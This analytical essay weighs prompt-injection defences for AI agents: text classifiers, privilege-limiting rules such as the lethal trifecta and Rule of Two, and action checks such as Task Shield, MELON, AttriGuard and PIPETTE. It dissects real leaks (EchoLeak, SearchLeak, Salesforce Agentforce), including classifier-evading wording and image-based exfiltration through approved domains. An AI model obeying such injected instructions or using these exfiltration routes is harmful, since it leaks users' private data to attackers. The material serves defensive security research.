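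Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, were much better. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 3.7% of attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet in use, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, consist of probes that look for injections in what Claude reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. The published comparison is between using both and using neither, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inspecting text.

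Opus 5 was also harder to attack without this help. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A classifier helps more when an assistant runs on one of the weaker models, because more of the attacks the classifier stops would otherwise have worked.

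### What attackers are doing now

A classifier trained on known attacks is most useful if real attackers mostly use known attacks. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

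Many of the remaining injections were not especially dangerous. Some were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others tried to get assistants to recommend a business, add context to a summary, or stay away from the site. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to make the assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged that even these were simple and mostly came from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It found few signs of the advanced techniques security researchers published in 2025.

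Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's study with one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Reused templates would be fairly easy for a classifier to detect, since a provider that has seen one copy can train on it.

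Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a much steeper rise. Detections of longer malicious texts increased roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, and approached 1% of all prompts the company observed in May. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because attacks planted in documents and other content tend to be longer than those that users type. This inference is plausible, but the figures are not a count of planted attacks. In its press release, Check Point goes further than in the report and calls the increase consistent with indirect injection becoming "a routine attack path".

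Check Point sells protection against these attacks, and its figures come from its own detectors. If those detectors wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless prompts, they would produce about as many detections even if there were no attacks. A constant error rate couldn't explain the fivefold rise, but a retrained detector or a change in the mix of customers could explain part of it. The report's summary also doesn't give the number of detected attacks that would have worked.

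Both sets of figures support using a classifier now, since many of the attacks people have found are crude enough for one to catch. But Google's search began with known phrases, so it would have missed an injection written as a polite office note. It also didn't cover email or most social media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do more on an attacker's behalf and attackers have begun to automate their work.

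## The case that the flaw lies in the application's design

Retraining a classifier on last month's attacks reduces the number of hostile emails that reach the model, but the email assistant can still do just as much after reading one. Critics of filtering think developers should worry mainly about what the assistant can do. Their argument has four premises:

1. The language model enforces no boundary between instructions and data.
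2. An attacker can place text in the model's input.
3. The application holds privileges that the attacker lacks.
4. The application acts on the model's output without an independent check.

If all four conditions hold, any text that manipulates the model lets the attacker use the application's privileges. A filter only lowers the chance that such text reaches the model.

The email assistant meets all four conditions. Anyone who has the user's address can send text to the model. The assistant can open salary files that a stranger can't, and it sends whatever message the model composes. David C advises developers to judge an injection's possible impact by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. In this case, a stranger could run searches and send email as the user.

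A simple formula shows which factors each defence changes:

expected harm = n × m × f × d

Here n is the number of hostile emails, m is the share the classifier misses, f is the share of those the model acts on, and d is the average damage from each successful attack. In the earlier example, n was 200, m was 10% and f was 30%, so the expected harm was 6d. A better classifier reduces m and a better-trained model reduces f. To reduce d, the developer has to take away some of the application's privileges or check its actions.

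The first premise is the most open to dispute, because models do learn to treat tool output as information, and the newest ones rarely follow an injection. But the argument holds even if failures are rare. If a model follows one hostile text in a thousand, nobody can tell beforehand which one it will be, so a developer can't rely on the model as they would on a password check. Better models lower that failure rate, which may be enough for an application where a successful attack would do little harm.

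*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, applies the argument to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw runs the model that reads untrusted content and the software that executes its tools in the same security domain, and that software has full system privileges. Under these conditions, *ASTELD* treats prompt injection as an "authorization bypass" rather than a content moderation problem.

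### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own privileges for someone who has fewer. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 note by Hardy, describes a case at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had to write usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the operators let it write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

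Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

The email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. When it opens a salary file, the file store confirms that the user's credentials are valid but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf it is acting.

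*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems. It classes indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense and argues that decades of operating-system defences apply to it. David C is less hopeful, calling language models "inherently confusable". Developers can repair a classic confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection.

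Both can be right, because an operating system can limit a confused model's privileges without making the model less confused. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code that handled every file name the same way, so one fix would have covered every later case. The email assistant has to infer from text which file to open and who to send it to, and some texts will lead it to the wrong answer.

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the user's files, so after the assistant reads a stranger's email, it shouldn't be able to either. The rule would have stopped the theft of the salary files.

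Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the request about Dana's document. Dana can't search the user's files, and the assistant has to read Dana's email to find out which document to send. A developer who wants to keep this feature has to add an exception, such as asking the user to confirm the document, or use a design that keeps Dana's text from controlling anything except which document is sent.

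### What carries over from SQL injection

In both prompt injection and SQL injection, an attacker supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. David C notes that this is also true of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser, and of buffer overflows, in which too much input overwrites a program's memory.

Prompt injection may also follow the history of SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

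The remedy for SQL injection can't be applied to prompt injection. A database works out the structure of a parameterised query before it fills in the values, so a value that contains SQL can't change the command. David C also gives the example of ARM processors, some of which can tag memory by its purpose and keep memory with different purposes separate.

A language model never fixes the structure of its task as a parameterised query does. A developer could send the email through a separate channel, but the email would still have to influence what the model does next. In the request about Dana's document, for example, the email determines which file the assistant looks for. In a database, this would be like letting a stored value determine the next command, which parameterised queries are designed to prevent.

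Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. A model that ignored everything in an email could not do much with it. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will find an exact equivalent of the parameterised query, though it isn't a proof. David C says only that a complete fix may well never exist.

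David C groups classifiers with two other defences, training models to favour the developer's instructions and marking untrusted text as data. All three are attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C still recommends making attacks harder, but is wary of filters that block known phrases and of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Monitoring can also help, because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right and a failed tool call may be an early sign of an attack.

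### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and outside communication) is a quick test of whether an application is open to data theft. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

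Developers can easily overlook such a route. Any web request can carry data in its address, including a request to load an image or open a link the user clicks. If the email assistant's chat window displays images from the web, removing the sending tool would not be enough. Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different makers, and then no single vendor can fix it.

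Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three properties. He is deeply suspicious of guardrail products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. Injections can still appear in the content ChatGPT reads, and OpenAI says they can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

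The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected email could also get the assistant to delete the user's calendar, which requires no route out. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this limitation and welcomes a broader rule from Meta. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

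- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only with human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's main example, Email-Bot, closely resembles the email assistant. The table applies Meta's options to the request about Dana's document.

| Property the developer removes | What changes | Effect on the request |
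|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Works if Dana is on the list, but so would an attack from Dana's hijacked account |
| Sensitive systems and private data | The assistant runs without real data, for example in a test environment | Fails, because there is no document to send |
| State changes and external communication | The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user has approved the draft | Works if Dana is a trusted recipient or the user approves |

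An agent can also switch configurations during a session. For example, it might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

The third option is probably the most practical for the email assistant, but it may depend on the user reading each draft carefully. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports an Anthropic study in which researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were using a coding agent. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

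Anthropic reports that auto mode, its automated safeguard, would have blocked 89% of those commands. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

This is good evidence that a developer can keep all three properties and still stop most attacks. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts, for example, that auto mode could catch a software package whose setup instructions include running a second, malicious package. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 separate attacks would be.

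The opposite objection is that removing one property may not be enough. In the conference talk that Infosecurity Magazine covered, Ariel Fogel called both rules "helpful heuristics" but said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. The magazine doesn't identify that research, but such attacks are easy to imagine.

Suppose the email assistant reads untrusted mail and private files but can't send anything. An injected email could still make it put the wrong bank details in a summary, and the user might then pay the attacker. Meta counts misinformation in a response among the less serious outcomes, but this seems to understate the harm when the user acts on the misinformation.

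An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta's second property also covers access to sensitive systems, so an agent without that access should be able to change only things that don't matter much. The developer still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and may get it wrong.

Fogel also described failures of the controls that developers use to remove a property. In some attacks, a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because it already included the commands the agent needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

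### Injection as a route to an ordinary flaw

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, prefers to discuss specific bugs rather than prompt injection in general. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker estimates that around 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection. The figure is a personal estimate, but Thacker supports it with three bugs in an application that lets people chat with their email.

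All three attacks begin with an email that tells the model to leak a summary of the user's messages. In the first, the application displays an image whose web address contains the summary, and the browser sends the summary to the attacker when it requests the image. The developer can fix this by loading images only from trusted domains or by asking the user first. In the second, the agent emails the summary to the attacker, so the fix is to have the user approve outgoing mail. In the third, the agent visits a web address that contains the summary. Blocking all web requests is the safest fix, but the developer could instead allow only addresses the user has supplied.

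None of these fixes depends on how the attacker words the email. Thacker complains that some companies treat reports of such bugs as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even though each bug needs its own fix.

A fixed rule can have holes too. Claude's tool for fetching web pages had a rule similar to Thacker's last fix. It could visit addresses that came from the user or a web search, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a website that led Claude through a series of links, one letter at a time, to spell out the user's name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. This blocked the route however an attacker worded the text, whereas a classifier retrained on Paul's text might miss a reworded version.

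Thacker makes an exception for applications such as an AI that triages security alerts. An attacker could plant text in a company's logs that causes the model to ignore a real threat. The developer would have no outgoing message or tool call to block, because the harm is that nobody receives an alert. A person could review everything the model dismissed, but then the company would gain little from using the model. Thacker advises improving the developer's instructions, the input filters and the model's training, and accepting the remaining risk.

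*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks attacks into components, also finds that attacks on AI security analysts often need no return channel. An attacker can succeed without the agent sending anything or changing any other system, so the Rule of Two offers little help against these attacks.

An article published by O'Reilly takes a similar position to Thacker's, arguing that "the injection isn't the breach; the action is". It too makes an exception for decisions of pure judgement, such as whether an email is phishing, and suggests making their consequences reversible and sending decisions above some threshold to a human. This only partly solves the problem for alert triage, because if the threshold depends on the model's severity rating, an injection that lowers the rating also keeps the alert away from the human. A classifier can reduce this risk in applications like alert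 triage, where no redesign would remove it.

### EchoLeak, component by component

Microsoft 365 Copilot is like the email assistant, but it couldn't send email on its own. It answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question later, and didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The flaw is known as EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of vulnerabilities. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs explained how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences.

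Microsoft used classifiers to keep injections from reaching Copilot's model. The researchers wrote their instructions as a polite office note to the email's human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifiers let the email through. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because it could easily be a set of instructions for a person.

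The attack also required Copilot to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on topics that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each one. A question about any of these topics could bring the email into the model's input alongside internal documents. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in a web address. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected data, the problem Hardy called the confused deputy.

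**Link redaction.** Before showing an answer to the employee, Copilot removed any links to outside websites. It recognised the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. So the researchers could get a working link into the answer, but the employee would still have had to click it.

The researchers had Copilot produce an image instead of a link so the attack wouldn't need a click. The same variant got the image past the redaction. Browsers request images as soon as they display a page, and that request would carry the stolen data in the image's address.

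**The trusted proxy.** Microsoft's Content Security Policy allowed the browser to load images only from listed domains. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and a service on that domain would fetch any web address given to it. The browser sent its request to that service, which passed the stolen data to the attacker's server.

The email also asked its recipient never to refer to it, citing compliance, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said that no customers had been affected.

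Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, identify one design change that would have stopped the attack. They write that if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, "EchoLeak fails by design". The attacker's instructions would not have been in the same input as the company's data, so neither the wording of the email nor the gaps in the later defences would have mattered. Repairing one of those defences would have achieved less. For instance, removing Teams from the list of image sources would have stopped the automatic leak through images, but the attacker could still have used a link.

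Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and ran no experiments, so this conclusion rests on reasoning alone. The reasoning is convincing for EchoLeak, but the change has drawbacks. When an employee asks about a project, Copilot would leave out a client's emails unless the employee explicitly asked for outside sources. Copilot would also have to track where text came from, because the simplest version of the rule would treat the attacker's email as trusted if a colleague had pasted it into an internal document.

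Ravia draws a different lesson from the attack and calls for guardrails that detect when untrusted text is used to access data outside its own scope. Ravia compares them to stack canaries, which protect programs against one kind of buffer overflow. Aim Labs' parent company sold such guardrails, and Ravia gives no figures for how well they work. EchoLeak shows that one carefully worded email could get past Microsoft's classifiers, but not how many other attacks they had stopped.

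### Two more leaks through trusted domains

A year later, the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained text for Copilot's enterprise search, which treated it as instructions as soon as the victim clicked. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email, which might include a security code, into the address of an image.

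Microsoft tried to prevent this by wrapping Copilot's finished answer in a code block, so that the browser would display any image tag as plain text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the wrapping took effect. The list of permitted image sources included Bing, whose image search fetches any address given to it, and Bing delivered the data to the attacker. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

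Researchers at Noma Security found a similar leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, in 2025. The attacker entered instructions in a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. The text remained in the customer database until an employee asked the agent about that enquiry. According to Noma, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the model couldn't distinguish legitimate data in its input from instructions that should come only from trusted sources. It followed the attacker's instructions along with the employee's and put customer data in the address of an image.

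Salesforce also restricted where images could come from, but one domain on its list had expired. The researchers bought it for about five dollars, according to O'Reilly's article. Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025, and according to Information Security Buzz, Salesforce had patched it by 8 September. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying the theft "would have been impossible" without the gap in the list.

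| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Salesforce leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text got in | An email from outside | A link containing search text | A public web form |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link | Asked the agent about an enquiry |
| Data within reach | Whatever Copilot had retrieved or held in the chat | Mail, calendar and files open to the victim | Customer and sales records |
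| How the data left | An image request through Teams | An image request through Bing | An image request to an expired domain |

In all three cases, an image request carried the data to a domain that the vendor had approved. A list of approved domains is a fixed rule outside the model, the kind of control that critics of filtering prefer. The lists failed because each included a domain that could pass data to anyone or that anyone could buy. A developer who relies on such a list therefore has to keep checking what each approved domain can do.

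Reddy and Gujral's proposed change, keeping outsiders' emails away from internal data, would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's text arrived as if the user had typed it. For the same reason, a classifier that scanned only emails and documents would never have received the text.

Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before Varonis found SearchLeak. But Copilot could still read everything the user could, and its pages could still load images from domains that would pass data on, so the attacker only needed a new way in. Willison describes a related problem from May 2026 in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the message.

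All three leaks depended on ordinary web flaws, as Thacker would expect, and a vendor could stop each demonstrated attack by repairing one flaw. Salesforce took back the expired domain and now prevents its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. These measures protect customer data even if another hostile enquiry gets past a filter, but they don't stop the enquiry from changing what the agent tells an employee.

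## The case for checking actions instead of text

A developer who can't remove any of the email assistant's tools can still inspect each tool call before the application executes it. In the request about Dana's document, this check would happen at step 4, before the message goes out. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the change as asking "Does this serve the intended tasks?" instead of "Is this harmful?" A text classifier and an action check can therefore give different results for the same email.

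| What the assistant reads | Text classifier | Call the model then proposes | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite office note that asks for the salary files to go to an outside auditor | Probably passes it | Send the salary files to the auditor | Blocks the call, since the user didn't ask for it |
| A security memo that quotes a known attack phrase | May block it | Send Dana the budget document | Allows the call |
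| Dana's email, with an injected line at the bottom that the model ignores | Blocks it, so the assistant can't find the document | Send Dana the budget document | Allows the call |
| A forged notice that Dana has a new address | Probably passes it | Send the budget document to the new address | May allow the call, since the tool and document are right |

The action check does better on the office note, the memo and Dana's email because it can use the user's request, which a text classifier doesn't receive. The forged notice could get past both.

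*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example much like the office note. An injection posing as a company procedure instructed the agent to collect the messages from every Slack channel and send them to an outside site for an audit. It got past PromptArmor, the filter built on a general-purpose language model. The wording was unremarkable, but no user had asked the agent to send messages to that site.

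### Comparing each step with the user's goals

Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from the user's request and store it as a goal. For Dana's document, the goals would be to find Dana's last email about the budget and to send Dana the document it mentions. The model then extracts instructions from tool outputs and from the agent's plans and tool calls, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each goal. Task Shield treats an instruction as misaligned if its scores add up to 0.

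A step can score well without completing anything. In an example from Jia and colleagues, checking which meeting rooms are free gets a high score if the user wants to book one. An instruction to send salary files to a stranger should score 0 on both goals in Dana's case.

Task Shield blocks a misaligned call and reminds the agent of the user's goals. If the misaligned instruction is in an email, the agent still gets the email, with a warning attached, and can use the rest of it.

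Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both agent and checker. Under the strongest of three attack templates, attack success fell from 47.7% to 2.1%, and the share of user tasks completed rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt to it may defeat it. The scoring rule looks rather lenient, because any credit towards any goal is enough. An attacker could try to present the theft as part of the user's task, for instance by claiming that the auditor must see the salary files before the budget goes out.

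### Running the agent again without the user's request

A hijacked agent's next tool call depends mostly on the injected text, so the agent should make much the same call even without the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a test. Before the application executes a call, MELON runs the model a second time on the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It stores the tool calls from this second run and stops the agent if a call in the original run closely resembles a stored one.

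To compare two calls, MELON turns each into a short description, converts the descriptions to vectors, and checks their similarity against a threshold of 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the wording of a message can vary between runs.

Suppose an outsider's email asks for the salary files. In the second run, the model has no other task, so it will probably search for the files and address a message to the outsider. The calls match if the original run does the same. If it ignores the email and writes to Dana, the calls differ and the assistant can finish its work. The stored calls remain available for later comparisons because a hijacked agent may complete the user's task before starting the attacker's.

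With GPT-4o, MELON reduced average attack success across four static attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%, but it made about twice as many model calls. It also stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not errors. They have a point, but a user who wrote the list would still want the work done. Similarly, if Dana's email says "please send me the budget document", the second run might send it too, and MELON would then stop a legitimate task.

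MELON's full title calls the defence provable, based on an error bound for a version that averages the similarity scores from n different neutral prompts. If harmless calls have an expected similarity μ below the threshold θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, that is about 0.03%. A similar bound applies to missed attacks. But the bound assumes that the runs err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same email in each. It also assumes that the expected similarity for attacks stays above the threshold, and an attacker will try to push it below.

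### Running it again with weaker outside text

AttriGuard also runs the agent twice, but it keeps the user's request and weakens the outside content instead. A call that the user's request supports should survive this change, while a call that an injection caused should disappear. The procedure has four steps:

1. A separate language model rewrites each new tool output so that it still gives information but no longer gives orders. It turns structured data into plain sentences and direct address into the third person. An order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent.
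2. The agent's model chooses its next call again, using the rewritten outputs. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same, so that the two runs can't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
3. AttriGuard looks for the proposed call in the second run. A call with the same tool and arguments passes. If only the tool matches, a language model judges whether the call is still consistent with the user's request.
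4. The application executes a call that passes, with the arguments from the original run. AttriGuard blocks any other call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

He, Zhu and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as a call's control effect:

control effect = log p(call with the original outputs) − log p(call with outputs that can inform but not steer)

If the search for salary files has a probability of 0.9 with the original email and 0.009 with the weakened one, its control effect is log 100, or about 4.6. The probability of sending Dana's document might fall only from 0.95 to 0.9, an effect of about 0.05, because the weakened email still names the document. Model providers don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears in a single second run.

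He, Zhu and colleagues tested the AttriGuard defence on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. None of the four static attacks succeeded against either model, whereas about 16% of attempts succeeded on average without a defence. Before testing, they removed 62 of the 944 attack cases. In those cases, the attack needed no tool call or the user had let outside content decide what to do.

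AttriGuard raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. Llama lost most in the travel environment, where a task can take up to 18 tool calls and each one has to pass. If 98% of legitimate calls passed, about 30% of 18-call tasks would have at least one call blocked. AttriGuard also made tasks take about three times as long, 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini.

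In a harder test, an automated attacker knew how AttriGuard worked, saw which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases (6.6%) with Gemini and six (9.8%) with Llama. Against MELON with Gemini, it succeeded in 82% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard with Gemini.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker did this by removing the orders and merely mentioning that the site had more information. Visiting it then looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so the call survived the rewriting.

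### Training the agent to check its own actions

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) builds the check into the agent's model. It trains the model to reason before each action, checking the latest tool output for instructions and verifying that every planned call serves a goal the user has authorised. Tool outputs may supply data for that goal but can't authorise a new one. For example, Dana's email may determine which document the assistant sends, but it can't add a second recipient.

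The agent trains on tasks that contain injections and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. This reward alone can make an agent too cautious, because quitting early and obeying the attacker both score zero. But the developer knows where the injection is during training, so the software can compare how likely the model would be to write each token if told to ignore the injection and if told to follow it. The software rewards tokens that are more likely under the first instruction, such as Dana's address, and penalises those that are more likely under the second, such as the outsider's address.

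This training needs many attacks, which developers collect with automated red-teaming tools that probe a model for weaknesses. He, Wang and colleagues ran two existing tools against the same small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used standard reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

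PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method. Help Net Security emphasises this pattern in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, but it is weak evidence that a larger collection generally does harm. Only the original gap, 19 tasks against 11, is large. In the other three comparisons, the two copies differed by one or two tasks out of 40.

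He, Wang and colleagues think both tools kept rewording a few techniques that worked. To measure this, they had a language model rate how well each collection's techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, and the ratings stopped rising early in the red-teaming. PIPETTE's red-teaming tool earns an extra reward for a successful attack that its earlier techniques don't explain. It found 8,299 attacks, even more than PISmith, and the same standard training on them brought the worst result down to 20%. The variety of attacks therefore seems to matter more than their number, although nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

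After the full PIPETTE training, automated attackers that revised their texts over about 250 attempts breached between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and the attack. The highest rate, 10%, was for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, down from 92.5% before training. These tasks were harder to defend than average, because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B. But the attackers used a small model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger or better-informed attacker might breach more tasks.

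The same four researchers had described a similar method, RETA, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026). RETA also combines reasoning about the user's task with a reward for varied attacks. In that paper's own tests, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time.

A PIPETTE-trained agent needs no second run, and on harmless tasks it took at most about 0.6 seconds longer than the original. But developers who rent their model would usually have to use an external check instead.

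### Keeping the user's task alive

PIPETTE's tests also show that an agent can complete fewer of its users' tasks with a classifier than with no defence, even when the classifier correctly spots attacks. One attack imitated the formatting that separates the turns of a chat. Meta's Prompt Guard limited it to 0.24% success on Qwen3-4B, lower than PIPETTE's 1.43%. But the agent protected by Prompt Guard completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.90% for an agent with no defence and 58.10% for the PIPETTE-trained agent.

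When Prompt Guard flags a tool output, it discards the entire output, including the data the agent needs. False alarms can't explain the loss, because on harmless tasks the agent behind Prompt Guard did slightly better than the undefended one. An attacker could stop the email assistant from working by adding an obvious injection to a document it has to read.

This problem comes from how the application responds to a detection, not from inspecting text. PromptArmor also inspects text, but it removes only the injected passage. MELON checks actions but stops the whole task when it finds an attack, and the agent it protected completed only 23.81% of tasks under the same attack.

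### Are these checks more reliable than classifiers?

One objection is that all of these methods still rely on statistical judgements. Task Shield depends on a language model's scores, MELON on a similarity threshold, and AttriGuard on rewritten text and sometimes a judge. AttriGuard is "not provably robust", as He, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the checking models also read the attacker's words. In the adaptive test, some injections included instructions for AttriGuard's rewriting model to leave them unaltered. Those attempts failed, but a fixed rule, such as allowing mail only to addresses the user has named, would not rely on a model that an attacker could manipulate.

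Defenders of action checks can reply that an action is harder to disguise than text. An attacker can word a request for the salary files in thousands of ways, but the attack only works if the assistant sends those files to somebody. Rewording the email doesn't change the attachment or make Dana the recipient. The RETA paper similarly argues that the user's task stays the same however often the attacker rewrites the injection.

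AttriGuard's results against adaptive attackers support this reply. MELON also checks actions, but its results don't. This may be partly because the two defenses handle disagreement between their two runs differently. MELON blocks a call only if it appears in both runs, so an attacker can succeed by making the second run differ. AttriGuard allows a call only if its second run supports it, so the attacker has to influence that run too, using text that has lost most of its ability to steer the model.

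Some harmful actions also look like what the user wanted. In the forged notice about Dana's address, only the recipient is wrong, so a check would need Dana's real address to catch the error. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with a defence that alters a model's internal activations. The defence largely prevented injections from triggering the attacker's own tool calls, but was only partly effective when the attacker changed an argument in a legitimate call. Russinovich suggests tracking where each argument came from.

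When a user asks the assistant to work through a to-do list, the list determines which actions serve the request. Task Shield accepts the list's items as the user's goals, MELON may stop the task, and AttriGuard excludes such cases. Comparing actions with the user's request can't reveal an item that an attacker added, because the user asked for everything on the list.

An attack may not need a tool call. Of 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models, 48 worked through what the agent told the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. Task Shield checks the agent's replies as well as its tool calls, but a summary that contains an attacker's bank details may still look like the summary the user asked for.

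## Do classifiers recognise attacks unlike their training data?

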